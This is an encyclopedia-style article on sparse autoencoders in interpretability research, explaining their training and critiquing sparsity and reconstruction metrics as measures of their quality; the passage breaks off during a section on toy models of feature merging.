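# Critiques of sparsity and reconstruction as measures of sparse autoencoder quality

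## How sparse autoencoders work and how their quality was first measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes in the internal activity of a larger one and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts, use SAEs to look for the concepts that a language model represents. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the results against, so in 2023 and 2024 researchers ranked new SAE designs mostly by how closely the SAE rebuilds the activity and how few directions it needs to do so, both of which are easy to compute. From 2024, critics argued that a design could improve on these measures while the concepts it found became less faithful to the model, or no more useful.

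### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model. The model's activation vectors have 512 entries in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Elsewhere in the network, each entry is the output of a single neuron.

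Individual neurons often respond to more than one concept. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so gives each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. A concept that the model itself represents is called a feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

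Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. They varied how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, but this interference does little harm if the neighbors are rarely active at the same time. Larger networks can store many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions n, even though only n directions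 can be mutually perpendicular.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. It starts from the assumption that an activation vector **x** is approximately a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of a few directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length one and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength, which is zero for most directions on any given token. The SAE has to learn the directions and also a rule for computing the strengths. The encoder supplies the rule:

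$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then adds the directions back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each unit of the SAE, with its encoder weights and decoder direction, is a latent. Much of the early literature also calls these units "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose "latents" in *Gemma Scope* to avoid assuming that what the SAE has learned is what the model represents. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width. Bricken's team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

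Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over millions or billions of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The researcher wants to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The penalty therefore uses the sum of the activations instead. The decoder directions must keep a fixed length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking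 the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

The L1 penalty has the side effect of making activations too weak. Suppose an SAE has one latent, whose direction fits the input exactly and whose correct strength is *a*. If its activation is *f*, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$. For *a* larger than λ/2, the loss is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, so the activation is too weak even though the direction is right. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage in trained SAEs and found that it worsened as λ rose.

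TopK SAEs avoid the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the k largest latent activations on each token, set the rest to zero, and trained on squared error alone. The researcher picks the number of active latents directly and has no λ to tune. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, however much information its activation vector carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the n × k largest activations across each batch of n tokens, so tokens averaged k active latents but could individually have more or fewer. One of their SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the latents that fire on one input then no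 longer depend on the other inputs in its batch.

A third way to do without L1 is the JumpReLU SAE. Each latent has a learned threshold below which its activation becomes zero, and training penalizes the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient. Gemma Scope is a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them, or more than 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, on every layer of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on selected layers of the 27B version. Training took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Academic groups could not easily have paid for that, which is one reason Gemma Scope matters for testing SAEs as well as for using them.

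### L0, reconstruction error and the frontier plot

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A lower L0 means a sparser code, and, researchers hoped, a more readable one.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. It depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus that fraction is the variance explained. If an SAE's error is a quarter of the baseline's, it explains 75% of the variance.

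MSE treats every part of the vector alike, whether or not the rest of the model makes use of it. Loss recovered brings the model back in. One runs the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation and measures how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a later benchmark suite, write the score as

$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

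where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^{*}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation, a baseline that later drew criticism. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returned zeros would score 0. Rajamanoharan's paper has figures that show the scale. Gemma-7B had an ordinary loss of about 2.543, which rose to 2.688 when zeros replaced the output of one sublayer at layer 20. An SAE that left the loss at 2.57 would therefore recover a little over 80%. In *Towards Monosemanticity* the main SAE, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and a wider one, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%.

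Neither sparsity nor reconstruction is enough to judge an SAE by itself, because either can be improved by making the other worse. Researchers therefore usually train several SAEs of each design at different values of λ or k, and plot each SAE as a point with L0 on the horizontal axis and loss recovered on the vertical. The curve through a design's best points is its sparsity-reconstruction frontier, and a better design has a curve that lies higher and further to the left. Readers can compare reconstruction at equal L0 along a vertical line, or the number of active latents each design needs for equal reconstruction along a horizontal line. Some papers plot an error instead, such as MSE or the increase in the model's loss, and better curves then lie lower and further to the left.

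Such a plot has to compare SAEs of the same width. A wider SAE has more directions to choose from, so it can match each activation more closely using the same number of them, and Gao and colleagues therefore call a comparison of MSE across widths unfair. Different measures of reconstruction can also rank the same designs differently. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels that Bussmann and colleagues tested, but it disturbed the model's predictions less at only one of them.

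### Linear and k-sparse probes

A more direct way to evaluate an SAE is to check whether a concept that humans can name has its own latent. The tool for this is the linear probe, which predates SAEs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a labeled property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer in a form that can be extracted with a weighted sum.

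An ordinary probe can use every entry of the vector, so its success does not show which entries carry the information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted the probe to at most k neurons. One way to choose them is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples and keep the top k. The probe is then trained on those alone. Its errors are also informative. For example, if it relies on a neuron that fires only on French nouns, it will rarely be wrong when it labels text as French, but it will miss most French text.

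The same procedure works on latents. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and, for each, found the single latent that best predicted the answer. Karvonen's team allowed one, two or five latents. Good accuracy with one latent means that the SAE represents the concept in that latent, even though it wasn't trained to find the concept. The test covers only concepts that people have labeled, and Gao's team warned that it rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

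### Why researchers relied on proxies

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about. An SAE is good, roughly, if its latents match the features the model uses and people can understand those latents. Researchers cannot measure the match directly because they do not know the true features, and they disagree about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the third but did not commit to it.

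Bricken and colleagues first tried to improve on proxies with a measure from information theory, under which the best decomposition is the one that needs the least total information to describe the data and the SAE together. In practice, runs with hundreds of active latents per token and a small reconstruction error could score better than sparser runs, and the measure did not generally agree with the researchers' own sense of which latents were interpretable. They instead read latents by hand, checked how often latents fired, watched the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models with known answers. Of these checks, reconstruction error is the only one that anyone can compute in minutes for any SAE on any model, and it became a standard measure along with L0.

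Theory also gave some reason to judge SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction. Finding a sparse code for data is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning, and under some conditions it has only one solution. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that if the data are sparse combinations of a dictionary's entries and the samples meet certain conditions, any method that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit must have found that dictionary, apart from trivial changes such as reordering its entries. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, researchers at the company Conjecture then tested the simplest version, a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty, on artificial activations whose features they knew. It worked, contrary to some initial expectations. *Taming Polysemanticity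 in LLMs* (2025) later gave a proof that one particular SAE training algorithm recovers every feature when the data follow an assumed statistical model.

These results apply to a language model only to the extent that its activations have the form the theorems assume, and reconstruction error cannot establish that they do. Trained SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the uniqueness theorems do not apply to them as stated. The mathematics still gives a reason to expect that training for sparse reconstruction helps recover the underlying features.

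Evidence from real models supported the same conclusion. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one team member, without knowing which he was rating, scored latents and neurons on how confidently and consistently he could explain them across the whole range of activation strengths, not just the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis and anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Some latents were very specific. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Forcing that latent to a high value made the model write Arabic script. The SAE never has access to how its latents affect the model's output, so this is independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

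Cunningham's team had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would fire. Latents scored higher on this measure than neurons, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Their advantage was large in early layers, but by layer 4 they only tied with ICA, and in the last layer the advantage was minimal. In a second experiment, the team changed how the model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" by editing its activations along a few directions at a time. This took fewer directions with SAE latents than with principal components. A dictionary trained with λ at zero, and so without a sparsity penalty, did not have this advantage.

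These results are good evidence that a sparse dictionary is easier to understand than raw neurons or a classical decomposition. However, they do not compare SAEs at different heights on the frontier plot. Researchers designing new SAEs in 2024 largely assumed that better sparse reconstruction would make the dictionary even easier to understand.

### Half as many latents: the Gated SAE

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into one part that determines which latents are active and another that computes how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, so it no longer pushes the strengths toward zero. The two parts share most of their weights, which keeps the encoder from doubling in size.

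The team trained Gated and ordinary SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Because a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, they gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50% larger. The Gated SAEs still had the better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction almost everywhere, and at many sites they reached the same loss recovered with half the L0. Removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the gain. When the team corrected an ordinary SAE's activation strengths without changing its directions, most of the gap remained.

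Then they checked whether people found gated latents easier to understand. Raters who did not know which design a latent came from marked 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). All the raters were authors or their colleagues, and a debugging problem broke the blinding for one group of Gemma latents. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06. The difference came mostly from the outputs of MLP sublayers, where it was 0.40, while in the residual stream it was slightly negative.

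The paper's conclusion, "similarly interpretable", is fair, because halving L0 came with a change in human ratings too small for some 340 judgments to distinguish from zero. This can be seen as good news, since the SAE became more faithful with no detectable loss of interpretability. But it also means that a large improvement on the frontier came with little or no improvement on the one direct check. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged this gap, and added that human ratings might themselves be only weakly related to whether a latent matters causally or helps with a task. Later the same year, Bussmann and colleagues did not run such a check for BatchTopK. They reported reconstruction and sparsity, and expected its latents to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the two designs are so similar.

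### When Goodhart's law would apply

Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 work by Hoskin. Critics of the sparsity-reconstruction frontier often have the law in mind, but it is easy to invoke too loosely. Showing that a measure is an imperfect proxy is not enough to invoke the law, since every proxy is imperfect.

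*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes the claim precise with a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Picking the candidates with the highest M selects for both a high G and a high ξ. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a pattern in which pursuing the proxy helps at first and the true goal declines only past some threshold. The successes of 2023 are therefore compatible with a later failure.

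For SAEs, M is the position on the frontier and G is the quality of the latents. There is little doubt that researchers have optimized for M, since most improvements to the original design aimed at the frontier, according to Karvonen and colleagues. M can also improve without G in principle. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate direction for every possible activation, but would reveal nothing about the model. Whether M improves without G in the SAEs that people actually train is an empirical question. Showing this requires a measure of quality that does not reduce to reconstruction and L0, and a series of SAEs along which the frontier score rises while that measure stalls (the weak form) or falls (the strong form). The measure also has to be sensitive enough to detect a real improvement,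 because an insensitive one would appear to stall either way. The Gated SAE ratings are too imprecise to settle even whether the weak form holds, since their interval runs from no gain to a gain of a quarter of a point on a two-point scale.

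## What reconstruction scores leave out

### Perfect scores that explain nothing

The easiest way to reconstruct activations perfectly is to give up sparsity. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 entries, so an SAE for it could have two latents per entry, one for positive values and one for negative. About half of its 1,536 latents would be active on every token, its squared error would be zero and its loss recovered would be 1. But it would explain nothing, because its latents would just be the model's own coordinate axes. Its high L0 would reveal the problem. But L0 would not rule out the infinitely wide SAE with one active latent that Gao and colleagues described, which would score best on both axes of the frontier plot.

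A short calculation shows how wide it would have to be. If the one active latent points at an angle θ to the activation, it can match only the part of the activation that lies along its own direction. The squared error is then sin²θ, as a fraction of the activation's squared length. Suppose activations point in all directions equally, and the SAE should explain 75% of the variance of each one. Some latent must then lie within 30° of every possible activation, because sin²30° is a quarter. In two dimensions, six latents spaced 60° apart are enough. In n dimensions, the directions within θ of a given latent make up at most ½ sinⁿ⁻¹θ of all directions, so the number of latents N must satisfy

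$$N \ge \frac{2}{\sin^{\,n-1}\theta}$$

For 30° the right-hand side is 2ⁿ. That is 1,024 latents in ten dimensions and more than 10²³¹ in GPT-2's 768.

Nobody will train that SAE, but real activations are unevenly spread across directions and any dataset is finite. An SAE can therefore get some of the same benefit with far fewer latents by giving each narrow cluster of similar activations its own latent. Neither axis of the frontier plot measures how much an SAE does this.

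Comparing the MSE of SAEs with different widths at the same L0 is unfair because L0 ignores how much information goes into choosing the active latents. Picking one latent out of N takes log₂N bits, which is 12 bits for a dictionary of 4,096 and 17 for a dictionary of 131,072. With 64 active latents per token, the wider SAE can therefore use about 320 more bits to describe the activation. Gao's team calls this a looser information bottleneck. The wider SAE should have a lower MSE even if its extra latents correspond to nothing in the model.

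### What 98% of the loss amounts to

The zero baseline in loss recovered is a problem, even though the metric looks safer than MSE. Replacing the residual stream with zeros halfway through the network erases everything the model has computed so far, so it can no longer make useful predictions.

To take an illustrative example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, which rises to 12 with zeros in place of the residual stream and to 2.67 with an SAE's reconstruction. The loss recovered is

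$$\frac{2.67-12}{2.5-12}=\frac{9.33}{9.5}\approx 98\%$$

A loss of 12 is worse than random guessing, since a model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens an equal chance would have a loss of 10.8. With such a high baseline loss, even a poor reconstruction can score above 90%. The same increase in loss can produce a much lower score elsewhere in a network. At the Gemma-7B sublayer that Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied, replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss by only 0.145, so an SAE that raised it by 0.17 would score about −17%. Loss-recovered scores are therefore hard to interpret without the losses used to calculate them.

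The best-known real case is OpenAI's largest SAE, which has 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained on 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures describe the same loss, but they look so different because loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvements take most of the training compute.

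Gao's team consider the compute figure more natural, and it gives a better sense of scale. But calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for comparable models, and researchers outside the company that trained a model often don't know this. The figure also doesn't mean that the SAE found a tenth of GPT-4's features, since getting every feature's strength slightly wrong could increase the loss as much as missing some features entirely. Partly for such reasons, Gao and colleagues also scored their SAEs with probes, explanations of latents and ablations.

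### Errors of the same size do different damage

MSE predicts the model's loss fairly well among SAEs of the same design. Gao's team found a clean relationship between the two when they varied only the width of their SAEs and held L0 fixed. MSE is less reliable for comparing different designs. TopK SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than other SAEs with the same MSE, so the direction of an error must matter as well as its size.

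Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstructions and, in a separate run, with random points at the same distance from the originals. The two substitutions therefore have the same MSE. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions did about 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as the random points, depending on the layer, as measured by both the rise in the model's loss and the KL divergence between its original and altered next-token probabilities.

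Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations for the damage. Shrinkage makes reconstructions too short, but shortening the original activation to the same length had almost no effect, and lengthening the reconstruction made the damage slightly worse. Random vectors at the same angle from the original activation as the reconstruction did about as little damage as those at the same distance. SAE errors could also have built up over a passage if they were correlated from token to token, unlike random errors, but replacing the activation at a single token still caused more than twice the divergence of the random baseline. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few extreme cases did not explain the average. Still, when Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, many were unremarkable and many were very bad. The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on the outputs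 of attention heads, at 0.9 to 1.7 times the baseline.

Part of the explanation is that models are far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) perturbed the outputs of MLP sublayers and found that the effect could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction. The paper proposes using the model's gradients during SAE training, because they predict the effect of a small perturbation better than the perturbation's length does.

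This uneven sensitivity also casts doubt on Gurnee's baseline, as Gurnee recognized. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a random perturbation may fall mostly where it makes no difference to the model. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two more realistic perturbations: the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, and the difference between two artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They deliberately kept the original activation out of both. Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier *Interim research report* (2024) moved an activation toward another real one. This partly subtracts the original activation, which is damaging in itself, and a later note on that report lowers confidence in its result.

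Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's gap for purely random points, but most of it disappeared when they used realistic perturbations. At layer 6, the SAE reconstructions and these artificial vectors did nearly the same damage. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

So SAE errors are probably not unusual, at least in GPT-2 small, the only model in the study. But if activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features, and SAE errors were roughly as harmful as such mixtures, so the SAE is leaving out some parts that the model needs. The criticism of MSE also still holds, because errors of equal length did very different amounts of damage.

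### Training on the model's output

If squared error values the wrong things, one answer is to stop training on it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the SAE's output into the frozen language model, run the remaining layers and minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$$

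where y is the model's original next-token distribution and ŷ the distribution with the SAE in place. The activation itself no longer appears as a target. An end-to-end SAE is free to ignore anything in it that has no effect on the output.

On GPT-2 small, at a given L0, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Braun's team looked closely at three SAEs from layer 6 that did similar damage to the loss:

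| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The last row is included because the basic method has a weakness. A network can compute the same output in more than one way, and the model probably computed its answer differently with the basic end-to-end SAE, since activations in all later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different latents, which is a problem if the latents are supposed to be the model's own features. Adding a penalty for squared error in the later layers largely fixed both problems. Activations in those layers were then about as close to the originals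 as with an ordinary SAE, most of the gain in L0 remained, and the latents scored at least as well on an automated test of interpretability. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

Braun and colleagues ask whether they have merely turned another measure into a target. They argue that optimizing for performance is right because an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. That is a fair reply to the charge that loss is an arbitrary score. It is less convincing as a reply to Goodhart's law, because their basic SAE matched the output well while the later layers' activations departed from the originals. They added the extra penalty to reduce that departure.

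Later experiments make the gains look less impressive. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along individual latents' directions. They expected end-to-end latents to have a larger effect than ordinary ones, because end-to-end training selects for that effect. The end-to-end latents had no larger effect, and those from the basic end-to-end method had the smallest. However, the comparison was at equal L0, which may be unfair to SAEs that need fewer latents. The blog version of *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) gives a possible explanation: the basic method may lower the divergence by moving activations into regions of space that real activations seldom occupy.

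Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit of end-to-end training with far less compute. Training ordinary SAEs on a mixture of KL divergence and squared error for only the final 25 million tokens closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the SAE and the original model. On Gemma 2 2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, falling behind only at the sparsest (20 active latents). A very small correction to the SAE's weights, of rank 2, captured more than half of the improvement. Much of the damage that ordinary SAEs do to the loss thus seems to come from a simple, shared error that can be removed without finding different concepts.

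SAEs with full end-to-end training did learn something different. They scored noticeably lower on several SAEBench tasks, despite having similar loss. Karvonen points out that this could reflect a flaw in the benchmark, if the model's real computations are more tangled than the concepts the tasks reward. Either way, two SAEs can have similar loss but different latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a starker case, in which SAEs whose decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting values matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on loss and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them.

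### What the residual error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what ordinary SAEs fail to reconstruct. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope and a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the activation, then tested the map on held-out activations.

A linear map can partly predict an SAE's error from the model activation, which would not be possible if the error were noise. The map typically explained about half of the variance of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72%. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained for most SAEs. Shrinkage can't be the reason, because the predicted error would then point along the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues infer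 that SAEs mostly fail to learn large parts of activation space. Wider and narrower SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens.

In the middle layers, when SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, the part of the error that the linear map can predict shrank, but the "nonlinear" part, which it cannot predict, hardly changed. If that continues, MSE will approach a floor as SAEs get wider. Gao and colleagues had already found that their curves of MSE against width fitted much better with a constant term, and suggested unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause.

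Engels and colleagues doubt that the nonlinear part of the SAE error consists of features that a bigger SAE would pick up. When they trained new SAEs on each part of the error, 59% of the variance in the nonlinear part was left unexplained, compared with 54% in the predictable part. The latents from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. Both differences are modest and come from the errors of a single SAE. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part can't be dismissed as harmless.

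Researchers tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear part of the error, with limited success. They first replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of existing latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main problem. They then tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs elsewhere in the network. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear part and at most about 10% of the whole error.

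It is still unclear what the rest of the error consists of. The analysis helps interpret reconstruction scores, since SAEs with the same MSE can have different mixtures of learnable and apparently unlearnable error. But it cannot show whether the latents an SAE learned are the right ones.

### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, keep reconstruction and replace L0. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who has the decoder. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activation to within an agreed error. Among SAEs that meet that error, the best is the one that needs the fewest bits, a form of Occam's razor known as minimum description length. With D directions in the dictionary and B bits for each latent's strength, the description length per token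 is at most about

$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

One public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. Describing an activation with it takes 7 bits for the strength of each active latent and 14.6 bits to identify the latent, or about 1,405 bits in total. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

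Under this measure, doubling the dictionary size adds one bit per active latent, so an SAE with 50,000 latents would have to reach the same error with an L0 of 62 to need fewer bits overall. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider an extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, of which one is active at a time. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits. This looks like an arithmetic slip, because 13,993 is the product of B and log₂D, while the formula adds them, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but by a much smaller margin than the paper reports.

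A dictionary that covers space evenly comes closer still. By the covering bound, explaining 93% of the variance with a single active latent takes at least 2¹⁴⁷² directions in 768 dimensions. Each token then takes about 1,480 bits, hardly more than the real SAE's 1,405. A huge dictionary is penalized heavily only if the bits needed to send the dictionary itself are counted. Ayonrinde's definition includes them, but the formula leaves them out because the dictionary is sent only once, however much data follows. Leaving them out is reasonable for an ordinary SAE but wrong for a dictionary that grows with the data. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits for the code, the remaining error and the dictionary together. It compares SAEs on a vision model with methods that switch whole groups of directions on and off. The groups gave shorter descriptions, with most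 concepts taking up two to four dimensions. L0 is a poor guide for these methods because it is unclear whether an active group of four directions should count as one or four.

Ayonrinde's team tested their measure on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of various widths to the same squared error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest had latents for small fragments or dense patterns. The SAE with the shortest description was between these in width, and its latents represented pen strokes that could be part of several digits. Pen strokes are the kind of feature one would hope to find, but the latents were judged by eye, and the images are far simpler than a language model's activations.

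Description length and L0 can also rank SAEs differently when features split, meaning that a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can have three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for A and B combined. The three-latent version lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, and it would lower L0 for any two features that sometimes occur together. But it takes slightly more bits to send which latents are on, 0.954 per token against 0.938, so it is worse by description length. If A and B instead occur together on 8% of tokens, the three-latent version needs only 0.685 bits per token and is better on both measures.

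The second case shows the limit of the idea, because how often A and B occur together is a fact about the text, and the model might still represent and use them separately. Summing the bits latent by latent also treats the latents as independent, which they may not be. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 does not respond to artificial combinations of latents as it does to real activations, even when the combinations copy some of the latents' statistical and geometric properties. In practice, the method does not train for short descriptions directly, so one has to train a range of SAEs to the same error and then choose among them. Bricken and colleagues had already tried a similar measure in 2023 and turned to other checks.

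*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats L0 and MSE as the rate and distortion of a lossy code, as in Shannon's theory of compression, and adds a third quantity, the distance between each latent's direction and the nearest true feature. Requiring each latent to match a single feature can never reduce the L0 needed for a given error, and can increase it when features often occur together. A dictionary that matches the true features may therefore score worse than one that mixes them. So far, researchers can measure the third quantity directly only on synthetic data.

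## Why a sparsity objective merges features: proofs and toy models

Small examples with known features, most of them simple enough to work through by hand, show how a dictionary that mixes features can be sparser than one that separates them. Some produce composite latents, which represent a combination of features such as "blue square". Others produce absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific latent can represent the general feature in its place.

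### Common combinations crowd out rare features

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) imagined a model with three features, A, B and C, and an SAE with three latents. A and B are common and often occur together, while C is rare. Ideally, each feature would get its own latent. But latents for "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" give a lower L0, as in the description-length example, and leave no latent for C.

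An ordinary encoder can produce this code. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B, each either 0 or 1, the three latents are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The negative weights make the single-feature latents inactive when both features are present, and the bias of −1 keeps the third latent inactive unless both are present.

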